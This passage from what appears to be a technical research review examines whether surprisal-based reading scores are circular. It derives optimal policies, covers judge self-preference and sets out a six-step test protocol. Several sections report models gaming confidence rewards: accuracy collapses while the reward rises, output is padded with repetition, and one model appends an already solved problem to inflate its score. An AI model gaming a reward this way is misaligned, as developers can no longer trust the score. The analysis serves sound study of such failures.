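The probability-based metrics are the closest comparison because they compute nearly the same quantity as mean surprisal. Their results show that real models can differ enough from human writers for a likelihood score to rank machine text first almost every time. Deutsch and colleagues treated this ranking as an error because they assumed that the human translations were better, but it might be correct as a ranking of reading effort. For example, "He has only one powerful cat" is a bad translation, but people may read it as quickly as the right one.

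Labels and shared misunderstandings of a task can bias judges that give verdicts in ways that don't carry over directly to a probability calculation. But such a judge may also reject a familiar-looking answer because it is wrong, whereas a surprisal score depends only on how probable the words are. A surprisal pipeline could therefore be either more or less biased than these judges.

Results on HealthBench give a rough idea of how much judges favour their own answers. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's overall scores with the majority verdict of five models, after allowing for how strict the judge was generally. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points, and the smallest Gemma model overrated its own by 10.9. Of the twelve judges, eight were within 2 points of zero and five underrated themselves.

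These points can't be converted into bits or milliseconds, but Cekini and colleagues found such a slight difference in predicted reading time for rewritten news articles that even a small relative error could account for it.

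## What happens when a model is optimised for the score

Training a generator on a biased score makes it produce more of whatever the scorer overrates, so a small scoring error on one phrase can greatly change how often the generator uses that phrase.

### The best policy for a surprisal reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy, π, is its probability distribution over the texts it could write in reply to a prompt. Suppose the reward for a text y is log S(y), the logarithm of the probability that the scorer assigns to it. This is the text's total surprisal with the sign reversed. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀, so that training doesn't damage its other abilities. The standard penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so training tries to maximise

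(average of log S(y) over texts from π) − β × KL(π || π₀)

Since KL(π || π₀) is the average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)], the two terms combine into

−β × average of log [π(y) / (π₀(y) × S(y)^(1/β))]

The part in round brackets isn't yet a probability distribution, but dividing it by its sum over all texts, Z, makes it one:

π₁(y) = π₀(y) × S(y)^(1/β) / Z

The objective now equals β log Z − β × KL(π || π₁). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π₁. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses several other rewards using the general version, in which e^(reward/β) replaces S(y)^(1/β).

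If the generator scores its own text, S equals π₀ and the best policy is proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β). Training then shifts probability from unlikely texts to likely ones without adding outside information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this sharpening.

In the earlier example about bread, the generator ends its answer with "gas", "bubbles" or "fizz" with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With β = 1, training squares these to get 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, then divides by their sum to get about 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015. The scorer's average surprisal for the last word falls by 0.51 bits. The average surprisal of readers who expect the three words with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 falls by only 0.07 bits. The table also includes the readers who expect "bubbles" most, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

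| Penalty β | Probability of "gas" | Scorer's surprisal | Readers' surprisal | Surprisal for readers who expect "bubbles" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 2.32 |

Training helps the first group of readers slightly, but much less than the score suggests. For the second group, the text becomes less predictable as the score improves.

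The formula also shows how a small scoring error can have a larger effect as β falls. Suppose two phrasings are equally likely at the start and equally predictable for readers, but the scorer's surprisal is half a bit too low for one of them. The best policy uses that overrated phrasing 59% of the time with β = 1 and 97% of the time with β = 0.1.

Penalties used in practice can be much weaker. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, set β to 0.005 by default. One can't put that number directly into the formula, because they also rescaled the rewards and stopped training after at most 117 updates, probably far short of the best policy.

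### Training on an unrelated scorer

If the scorer is fixed and its statistics differ from the generator's, the generator drifts towards the scorer's most probable text instead of its own. Suppose an unrelated scorer gives "gas", "bubbles" and "fizz" probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.44, 0.06 and 0.50, so "fizz" becomes five times as common. As β approaches zero, the generator always writes "fizz".

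At β = 0.5, training on the score lowers the scorer's average surprisal from 2.16 bits to 1.53 but raises the average for the first group of readers from 1.40 to 1.55. The scorer's average was 0.76 bits too high before training and is only 0.02 bits too low afterwards. A developer who checked only the scorer's accuracy on the new text would miss that training had made the text less predictable for these readers.

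Using an unrelated model as the scorer removes the advantage a generator has when it scores its own text, but only at first. Optimising the generator for the score trains it to match the scorer's statistics, including any that readers don't share, so the score can still become circular.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

Best-of-n selection, in which the generator writes n drafts and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, applies the same pressure more gently. If the generator scores its own endings for the bread answer, the system shows "gas" whenever at least one draft contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ. Two drafts raise the probability of "gas" from 0.80 to 0.96, almost as much as training with β = 1. With ten drafts, "gas" is practically certain.

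But selection has a limit that training lacks. A text can win only if the generator writes it, and a text with probability p appears among n drafts with probability at most n × p. Selecting from ten drafts can't make any text more than ten times as likely, however much the scorer overrates it. If the generator falls into a particular repetitive loop once in a million replies, users will see that loop at most once in 100,000. The limit weakens if the developer trains the generator on the winning drafts and repeats the process, since two rounds of ten drafts allow a hundredfold increase.

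Selecting text by a model's own probability can also be useful. Huang and colleagues generated 50 drafts per question with seven models on six tasks and kept the draft with the highest total probability. This often gave more correct answers than greedy search. For one model, they also found that correct solutions to mathematics problems tended to have a higher probability than wrong ones. Finding the most probable text is computationally very hard in general, so sampling 50 drafts and greedy search both only approximate it.

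### Why human prose is not the most probable text

Maximising the score would be a problem even with a perfect scorer. Suppose people write ten answers about bread and choose the last word of each independently, with a probability of 0.4 for "gas" and 0.3 for each of two other words. The most probable outcome is ten answers ending in "gas", but this has a probability of only 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. A typical set has about four such answers, and its surprisal averages about 1.57 bits per ending, compared with 1.32 when all ten end in "gas". The text with the lowest surprisal is therefore an outlier among human texts.

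Writers also have to tell readers things they can't predict. If a mechanic explains that a car won't start because of a corroded earth cable, the name of the part has high surprisal because the owner didn't know it. A model can lower its average surprisal by writing "an electrical problem" instead, or by adding a predictable sentence about consulting a professional, but neither change helps the owner fix the car.

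### Rewards made from a model's own confidence

The closest experimental evidence comes from studies that reward a model for being confident in its own output. Their goal is correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, so they can show how a generator responds to this kind of reward, but not whether people would find the resulting text easier to read.

He and colleagues compared five such rewards by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One reward is the average log-probability per token under the model being trained, which is mean surprisal with the sign reversed. Another is a majority vote, which rewards an answer that matches the most common answer in eight attempts.

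Accuracy rose at first, and with majority voting the early gains matched or exceeded those from training on the correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of attempts and penalty, and found that these mostly changed when the decline began. Their most stable settings still failed after about 1,000 steps. A penalty of β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

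Two smaller experiments show the sharpening directly. In the first, He and colleagues trained the model by majority vote on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 attempts per step. Over 50 steps, the share of the initially most common answer rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% on every problem. In the second, they used average log-probability as the reward on 25 problems, again one at a time. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original top answer, whether or not it was correct.

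Sharpening can produce both the rise and the fall. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers that earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, of which only the middle one is correct. To adapt this to reading, suppose a generator can choose between an awkward wording, a plain one, and a stock official phrase that the scorer rates as most predictable but readers find hard. Training multiplies each option's probability by e^(strength × reward), where strength plays the same role as 1/β.

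| Strength | Awkward wording | Plain wording | Stock phrase | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.21 |
| 2.2 | 24% | 52% | 24% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% | 1.88 |

At first the plain wording mostly replaces the awkward one, so readers benefit. Once little awkward wording is left, the stock phrase mainly replaces the plain wording. The average reward rises throughout.

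Lu and colleagues observed a severe version of this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor. Intuitor rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.43% to zero.

One problem was to add up the proper divisors of 284 (those smaller than 284), then do the same for the total. After 20 training steps, the model solved it. At the end of training, it calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, left 142 off its list of divisors, rechecked the incomplete list and gave a wrong answer. Its self-certainty was 101.6 for the wrong solution and 93.7 for the correct one.

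Researchers could see these failures because the problems had known answers. If a developer rewarded low surprisal hoping to make text easier to read, the rising score would look like success until people read the model's output.

### Shorter answers and repeated text

Some failures depend on whether the reward uses total or average surprisal. Adding a word can't lower a text's total surprisal, so a reward for a low total favours short answers. A reward for a low average can favour repetition. Suppose the generator writes "Yeast turns sugar into gas" twice, and each repeated word has a surprisal of only 0.2 bits. The total rises from 20 bits to 21, but the mean falls from 4 bits to 2.1 and the perplexity from 16 to 4.3. With ten copies, the mean is 0.58 bits.

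He and colleagues found both failures. When they rewarded the model for the product of all the token probabilities, its answers became too short. When they rewarded average log-probability or low average entropy, the model padded its answers with repeated text. In the steering experiment described earlier, strong weights on predicted reading time also made stories repetitive. Searching for translations that a reference-free metric rates highly produced the "powerful cat".

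Zhao and colleagues saw a similar contrast. Rewarding total log-probability quickly shortened the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model, and the model's accuracy fell. Rewarding average log-probability lengthened the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and made its training unstable. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller model already tended to repeat itself. When rewarded for low entropy, the smaller model ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt.

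But averaging doesn't always lengthen text. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, used four confidence rewards, all averaged over tokens, to train a model to write programs. The table compares these with a reward for passing tests.

| Measure | Confidence rewards, step 10 | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Test-based reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
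| Response length | About 7,300 tokens | 731 to 1,049 tokens | About 5,300 tokens |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

This model had learned to write long reasoning before its answers. Such reasoning probably contains many points where several continuations are plausible, so cutting it can raise average confidence even without a direct reward for brevity. The remaining text also became more repetitive. A developer can't predict the failure from the averaging alone, because it also depends on where the starting model is uncertain.

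One of the four models solved only 9.3% of the programming problems by step 200, while the model trained on tests had solved 15.4% at step 100. The training could still look like a successful way to save reading effort, because a reader might finish the shortened responses sooner.

### Early gains and ways to delay the decline

Training on confidence can still work well for a while. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with Intuitor and raised its accuracy on one mathematics test from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when they rewarded correct answers. On a programming test, which neither version was trained for, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with Intuitor and fell to 8.5% with the correct-answer reward. The starting model's confidence was evidently a useful sign of correctness. If low surprisal is similarly a sign that a generator's first drafts are easy to read,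 a little training on it might help readers too.

Part of Intuitor's early success may come from how it uses the score. The model writes seven answers to each problem. Intuitor subtracts the group's average self-certainty from each answer's self-certainty, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more likely. An error that affects all seven scores equally therefore cancels out. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to increase self-certainty directly, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. Direct adjustment can make the model more certain about any text, whereas Intuitor mainly changes which answers the model tends to write.

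Zhao and colleagues also compared two scorers, one that was updated along with the generator and one that was a frozen copy of the starting model. With the frozen scorer, the generator learned near step 100 to append another, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its self-certainty score, but its accuracy collapsed. Training with the updated scorer remained stable. The frozen scorer was an earlier version of the generator, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with an independent scorer. The collapse that Lu and colleagues reported occurred with an updated scorer, so updating the scorer doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

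Training on few problems can also help. With majority voting as the reward, He and colleagues found that performance stayed stable over 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but not on 512 or more. They suggest that the model memorises answers to a small set without changing its general behaviour. But majority voting doesn't reward individual word choices, so this result may not apply to surprisal. When Jin and colleagues used their four confidence rewards, training on 279 programming problems only delayed the decline. Response length collapsed around step 70, and the accuracy of the model trained on self-certainty eventually fell from 16% to 10%.

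The damage may be partly reversible if training stops early. Jin and colleagues trained models on self-certainty, then for 40 further steps with test-based rewards. A model that had trained on self-certainty for 50 steps reached 15.1% accuracy, about the same as one trained with test-based rewards from the start. After 105 steps of self-certainty, the same 40 steps brought accuracy to only 12.0%. Models first trained to lower their entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8% even after 105 steps of that training.

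Lu and colleagues designed a stricter way to use self-certainty. They rank the tokens in each answer from most to least certain, divide the ranking into ten bands, and compare answers band by band. An answer beats another only if it is more certain in at least eight bands, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible answers to the same problem. In one comparison, accuracy fell 0.7 percentage points from its peak with this method and 7.0 points with Intuitor. Randomly discarding the same share of answers didn't help.

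A reward for readability could use a similar rule, so that a few extremely predictable stretches can't make up for text that is otherwise hard to predict. But if the scorer underestimated surprisal throughout the generator's text, that text could win in every band, and the rule wouldn't remove the bias.

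## How to test a scoring pipeline for circularity

A team can test a reading score for circularity in six steps: calibrate the scorers, collect matched texts, compare the scorers, measure reading times, paraphrase the texts, and increase the optimisation. Researchers have used many of these methods separately, mostly to study judges that rate quality. No published study seems to have combined them to test a reading score.

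The team should first decide how large an error would change its conclusions. RoBERTa-RT predicted a gap of only 3.5 milliseconds per word between news articles and their rewrites, so an error of 2 milliseconds would matter. A test that can detect only errors above 10 milliseconds can't show that a score is accurate enough for that comparison, even if it finds no error.

### Converting scores to milliseconds

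A bit of surprisal from one model may correspond to more reading time than a bit from another, because some models' probabilities are more concentrated. The team therefore uses eye-tracking data for human-written text to fit the usual regression of reading time on surprisal and controls, separately for each scorer. If the slope is 6 milliseconds per bit for one scorer and 3 for another, a difference of 0.5 bits under the first and 1 bit under the second both correspond to 3 milliseconds of reading time. The team can convert a judge's ratings in the same way, using whole paragraphs instead of words.

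The garden-path studies by van Schijndel and Linzen and by Timkey and colleagues calibrated surprisal on ordinary sentences in this way. Using the fitted equation to predict reading times for text from several generators would be new.

The scorer's settings have to stay fixed after calibration. In *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish, one model's surprisal averaged 4.64 bits per word with the full preceding text and 7.48 with only three words of context. A slope fitted under one setting would predict incorrect times under the other.

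The team should then check the equation on held-out human-written articles. If the scorer can't predict how people read those articles, testing it for circularity is pointless.

### Rewriting the same articles with several models

Cekini and colleagues used one generator, GPT-5.6 Terra, and prompted it to write the same content in new words. The team can adapt that prompt to produce the matched texts, but a test for circularity needs several generators, preferably with more than one model from each family. Every scorer has to score every text, including the human originals.

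Some further precautions have no precedent in that study:

- A few journalists should rewrite the same articles. Otherwise, a difference between originals and rewrites could look like a difference between human and machine writing.
- The originals should be newer than the scorers' training data. A scorer that has memorised an original will give it low surprisal, which can hide a bias towards the rewrites.
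- The scorer shouldn't see the rewriting prompt, because it contains the original article, which the reader has never seen.

The prompt doesn't guarantee equal content, so someone has to check which facts each rewrite kept. In the pairs that Cekini and colleagues studied, rewrites that shortened the article more tended to have larger increases in predicted reading time per word (a correlation of −0.46) and smaller drops in surprisal. Articles from a generator that condenses heavily could therefore look hard to read per word even if they take less time overall, so the team should compare both time per word and total time.

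### Separating own-text advantage from real differences

Suppose models A and B each rewrite the articles and score both sets of rewrites. The table gives invented scores in bits per word.

| | A's text | B's text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Scorer B | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Average | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

According to scorer A, A's text is easier by 0.8 bits. According to scorer B, B's text is easier by 0.4. To separate the texts' general predictability from the scorers' preference for their own text, the team fits

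score = generator effect + scorer effect + γ × same family

where "same family" is 1 if the scorer and generator are related and 0 otherwise. In a balanced table like this one, γ is the average score for related pairs minus the average for unrelated pairs. Here it is 3.1 − 3.7 = −0.6, so the own-text advantage is 0.6 bits. Averaged over the two scorers, A's text is only 0.2 bits easier than B's.

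This model comes from research on judges. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, uses a version of it to correct for judges' leniency towards their own families. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* why the equation needs the generator effect. They had judges from four model families compare answers from all four. When they measured how much more each judge supported its own family than the others, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, every family got 3 to 8 percentage points more support from its own judge.

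Awuni and colleagues also recorded the probabilities that the judges assigned to the start of each answer. Average surprisal was about 1 bit per token for answers from the judge's own family and 2 bits for the rest. No model scored its own output, so the lower average came entirely from answers by other models in the judge's family. The 1-bit difference corresponds to nearly twice the gap that RoBERTa-RT predicted for the news articles, using the 6.7 milliseconds per bit that Berzak and colleagues found.

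Two models are too few for a test, because the equation fits any table of four scores exactly. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) uses a better method to reanalyse an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between human-written descriptions and ones written by the same five models. Żatuchin recalculated γ for all 120 ways of pairing the five choosers with the five writers, then counted how often it was at least as large as with the real pairing. With three models there are only six pairings, so p can't fall below 1/6. With four it can fall to 1/24, or about 0.04.

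Adding models strengthens the test more than adding text. Treating all 21,828 choices as independent made the models' preference for their own text look highly significant, but the pairing test gave p = 0.14. Żatuchin estimates that a test with five models and 200 choices per pairing would detect a preference of 5 percentage points 66% of the time. Using eight models would raise that to 86%, about the same as using five models and 3,000 choices per pairing.

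An average can also hide large differences between scorers. When Chae and colleagues let self-preference vary between their ten judges, its standard deviation across judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points on seven-point scales, though the average was not significant on any of them. The team should check the self-preference of the scorer it plans to use as well as γ.

### A bias that all models share

Suppose both scorers give the human originals 4.6 bits per word and the machine texts an average of 3.4, so the machine texts look 1.2 bits easier. If the real difference for readers is only 0.2 bits, both scorers underestimate the difficulty of machine text by 1 bit per word. Correcting this adds 1 bit to all four scores in the table, which leaves γ at −0.6. If neither scorer gave its own text an extra advantage, γ would be zero, however much both underestimated machine text in general.

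Real data show the same problem. In the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Yet the models' extra preference for their own descriptions was about 1 percentage point. For surprisal, *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that the median perplexity of machine text was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of human text under several older models. This is a difference of 1.2 to 2.1 bits per token, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of it readers would notice.

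*M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with three model judges, acknowledges that a preference shared by all three would cancel out of its bias estimate. It uses human ratings to limit that possibility. A reading score needs a similar check against human readers.

### Comparing predicted and observed reading times

Even a clear own-text advantage doesn't show which scorer is wrong. At 6.7 milliseconds per bit, scorer A predicts that people will read A's text 5.4 milliseconds per word faster than B's, while scorer B predicts that they will read it 2.7 milliseconds slower. The own-text advantage is 0.6 bits, however fast people actually read. If they read A's text 1.3 milliseconds faster, each scorer overestimates its own text's advantage by 4 milliseconds. If they read it 5.4 milliseconds faster, scorer A is exactly right and scorer B is off by 8.

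The fourth step is therefore to record people reading a sample of the texts and, for one scorer at a time, fit

observed time − predicted time = baseline + m × machine-written + k × kinship + length and frequency terms

"Machine-written" is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text. Kinship runs from 0 for human text and unrelated generators to 1 for the scorer itself. If m is positive, people take longer to read machine text than the scorer predicts, which is the shared bias that γ can't detect. If k is positive, the scorer underestimates reading time more for text from generators more closely related to it.

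The equation has to include word length and frequency because machine text may differ from human text in both. Longer words should add 3.8 milliseconds per word to the reading time of the news rewrites. Without these controls, the team could mistake that increase for an error of nearly 0.6 bits in surprisal.

There is an easy way to spoil this test. If the team pools several scorers and adds a separate effect for each generator, the reading times drop out of the estimate of k, because a text's observed time is the same whichever model scores it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges, does something similar. It takes how much more a judge prefers a related generator than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. If everyone rated the same answers, the human ratings cancel:

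(judge − people) − (control judges − people) = judge − control judges

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses a similar subtraction and finds no family preference in the three families it tests. Such designs can detect whether a judge treats models from its own family differently, but the human ratings don't help them detect a bias that all the judges share.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, avoid the cancellation by using human ratings in place of the generator effect. Their regression predicts a judge's score from the human score, the judge's general leniency, and separate terms for the judge's own answers and those from its model family. With nine models and nearly 600 prompts, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In a test of reading scores, observed reading time would replace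 the human rating. The team would also need human-written text, which Spiliopoulou and colleagues didn't include, to estimate the shared bias.

Relatedness between models is hard to measure. Grouping models by family name misses those distilled from a model in another family, and Pombal and colleagues call the best measure of relatedness an open question. Goel and colleagues compare models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but these may reveal little about how similarly the models phrase things. A more direct measure would be the correlation between two models' surprisals on text that neither generated, after controlling for word length and frequency. Using separate text keeps the measure independent of the scores being tested.

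A team could try part of this step on EMTeC, for which Bolliger and colleagues have already computed surprisal from all three generators. With only three generators, the team could estimate k only roughly. It could not estimate m, because EMTeC has no human-written text.

### How many readers and texts

Reading times vary so much that an effect of a few milliseconds takes a lot of data to detect. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, adults spent 364 milliseconds on a word on average, with a standard deviation of 284. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

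words per version = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

A difference of 3.5 milliseconds requires about 103,000 word readings per version. If each person reads 27 paragraphs of 120 words in each version and skips 36% of the words, the study needs about 50 people.

It also needs many texts, because a scorer's errors vary from text to text. RoBERTa-RT was off by about 15 milliseconds per word on a typical text. If these errors are random and unrelated within a pair, the team needs about 450 pairs to detect an average error of 3.5 milliseconds. The two kinds of noise add up, so a study that barely met both requirements would still be too small. Doubling both requirements gives 100 people and 900 pairs, with three people reading each version.

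Gruteke Klein and colleagues instead had about 106 people read each version of 162 paragraphs. That was plenty for their purpose, because simplification reduced reading time by 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers. But under the same assumptions, a test with 162 pairs couldn't reliably detect an average scoring error below about 6 milliseconds, however many people read them.

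These figures are only a guide. The two versions of an article share a subject, so some errors should cancel and the study should need fewer pairs. But readers respond differently to the same text, so it needs more people. A simulation can account for more of this. *Eyettention II* (2026) describes a model that generates artificial eye movements for new texts. Researchers can use such a model to simulate an experiment many times and count how often it detects an effect. This can help them plan the study but can't replace the readers, because the model's predictions may be wrong for machine text.

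The team should also choose its main reading measure in advance. Simulations in *False Positives and Other Statistical Errors in Standard Analyses of Eye Movements* (2015) showed that four common measures differ greatly in how easily they can be used to detect an effect of the same size. A bias that appears in first-pass time but not in rereading time may be present in both but harder to detect in rereading time.

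### Changing likelihood without changing ease

The first four steps can show that errors rise with kinship, but not that shared probabilities cause them. Awuni and colleagues faced the same limit when studying judges. When they added the judge's probabilities to their analysis, the same-family effect shrank by 61%, but something else could have made the answers both more probable and more highly rated. They suggest an experiment that varies predictability while holding quality fixed.

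For a reading score, the team holds meaning and measured reading ease fixed. Human editors and several unrelated models paraphrase each passage. Reviewers discard any paraphrase that changes the meaning, and the team matches the rest to the originals in word length and frequency. One group of people reads both versions, and the team keeps the pairs with nearly equal reading times. A second group then reads those pairs, because some may have looked equal only by chance.

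Suppose the original has 1.5 bits per word less surprisal than its paraphrase under the generator, and both groups of readers read the two versions equally fast. If the original has 0.9 bits per word less surprisal under the scorer, the scorer has reproduced 60% of the generator's difference. At 6.7 milliseconds per bit, the scorer's 0.9-bit difference predicts a saving of 6 milliseconds per word that readers don't get. When the generator scores its own text, it reproduces 100% of the difference by definition, and the experiment shows how much the score can change without any benefit to readers.

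The team may find few pairs with equal reading times because the more probable version is usually faster to read. That would be a good result, since it would mean that readers' expectations match the generator's probabilities. A paraphrasing model related to the scorer could replace the generator's typical wording with other wording that the scorer also rates highly, so the human paraphrases are the most important comparison.

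### Increasing the optimisation

A score can work well on ordinary drafts and fail once a system starts using it to select drafts. The sixth step is to use the score to pick the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts and show the winners at each level to new readers. The readers should also answer comprehension questions, in case the winning drafts leave out something important. The team should do this with both a related and an unrelated scorer. The table gives invented savings in milliseconds per word.

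| Drafts | Predicted saving, both scorers | Observed, related scorer | Observed, unrelated scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |

With the unrelated scorer, the observed saving is always half the predicted saving. Random scoring errors can cause this, because the chosen draft's score is often too good by chance. With the related scorer, the observed saving shrinks between 16 and 64 drafts while the predicted saving keeps growing. The team could use the related scorer to choose among up to 16 drafts, but not 64. If the observed saving shrank with both scorers, the cause would more likely be a weakness they share, such as giving repetitive drafts good scores.

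In the closest published experiment, Säuberli and colleagues steered stories with predicted reading time. They didn't test the strongest weights on readers because these often made the text repetitive, so the experiment can't show where the readers' benefit starts to lag behind the score. Within the tested range, the predictor remained fairly accurate. Its predictions for single words correlated with native speakers' reading times at 0.55, compared with 0.60 on unseen texts from its training collection.

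If the team used the score as a training reward, it would test saved versions of the generator from several stages of training. A pass applies only up to the last stage tested.

### Remedies and where they fail

Using **an unrelated or small scorer** can remove the advantage a scorer gives related models, but not a bias towards machine text in general. In detection tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, the small OPT-125M averaged only 7 percentage points below generators detecting their own text. Unrelated scorers may also be getting harder to find, since Goel and colleagues report that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

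**Ensembles.** If one of five scorers is related to the generator and gives its text an advantage of 0.6 bits, averaging all five would reduce that advantage to 0.12 bits. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference without removing it. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. An ensemble can also put unrelated generators at a disadvantage. If scorers A and B each favor their own text by 0.6 bits, averaging them gives both models' texts a 0.3-bit advantage over text from a third, unrelated generator. Adding more scorers also does not remove a bias that they all share.

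Training the scorer on human reading times addresses the problem directly, but Kiegeland and colleagues had reading times only for human-written text. During training, the weight on surprisal in their regressions tended to rise and the weight on word length tended to fall, so the surprisal values may partly have absorbed the effect of length. The trained models also tended to write more repetitively. For the largest GPT-2 they used, the share of distinct words in its output fell from 85% to 69% after training on the Provo collection. This repetition is a risk if the scorer supplies a reward, because the generator would drift towards text to which the scorer assigns high probability. A penalty for moving away from the original model reduced the repetition but also limited the improvement in predicting reading times.

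**Length and frequency.** A score based only on word length and frequency doesn't depend on a language model's probabilities. In the experiment by Säuberli and colleagues, a similar pair of features, word length and how widely a word is known, explained most of the effect of steering. But such a score can't detect a garden-path sentence or an unclear reference, and a generator could score well by using short, common words that convey very little. It is most useful as a baseline. If surprisal adds nothing to it on machine text, the team can remove the circularity by dropping surprisal.

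**Periodic human checks.** Only human readers can reveal a bias shared by all the models. They should read a random sample of current output, not just the highest-scoring texts, whose scores are most likely to be misleading. The team should compare the models' average scores with the readers', as well as checking the correlation. In *M-GATE*, the correlation between the judges' average and the human average was 0.78, and the judges scored 0.21 points lower than people, so they weren't too generous overall. Human checks are slow and expensive, and each one covers only the generators and types of text that people read. The team needs a new one after any major change to the generator.

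### From test results to permitted uses

The margin in this table is the largest error that wouldn't change the team's conclusions. A result counts as within the margin only if its whole confidence interval falls inside it. If several rows apply, the team should follow the most restrictive one for each use.

| Test result | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| The scorer fails to predict reading times for new human-written text | None as a measure of reading ease |
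| The scorer passes that test, but nobody has compared scorers or measured reading times on machine text | Comparing human-written texts |
| The own-text advantage exceeds the margin or is too uncertain | No ranking of generators that differ in kinship to the scorer |
| The own-text advantage is within the margin, but there are no reading times for machine text | Provisional ranking of the tested generators, with no comparison between human and machine text |
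| The scorer underestimates reading times equally for all tested generators | Ranking those generators, and comparing them with human writers after correcting the error |
| Prediction errors are within the margin for human text and every tested generator | Published comparisons of human and machine text, for the tested types of text |
| The score follows the generator's probabilities when reading ease is equal | No selection among drafts and no use as a training reward |
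| The score passes the reading and paraphrase tests, and readers still benefit under optimisation | Selection or training up to the highest level at which readers still gained, with periodic human checks |
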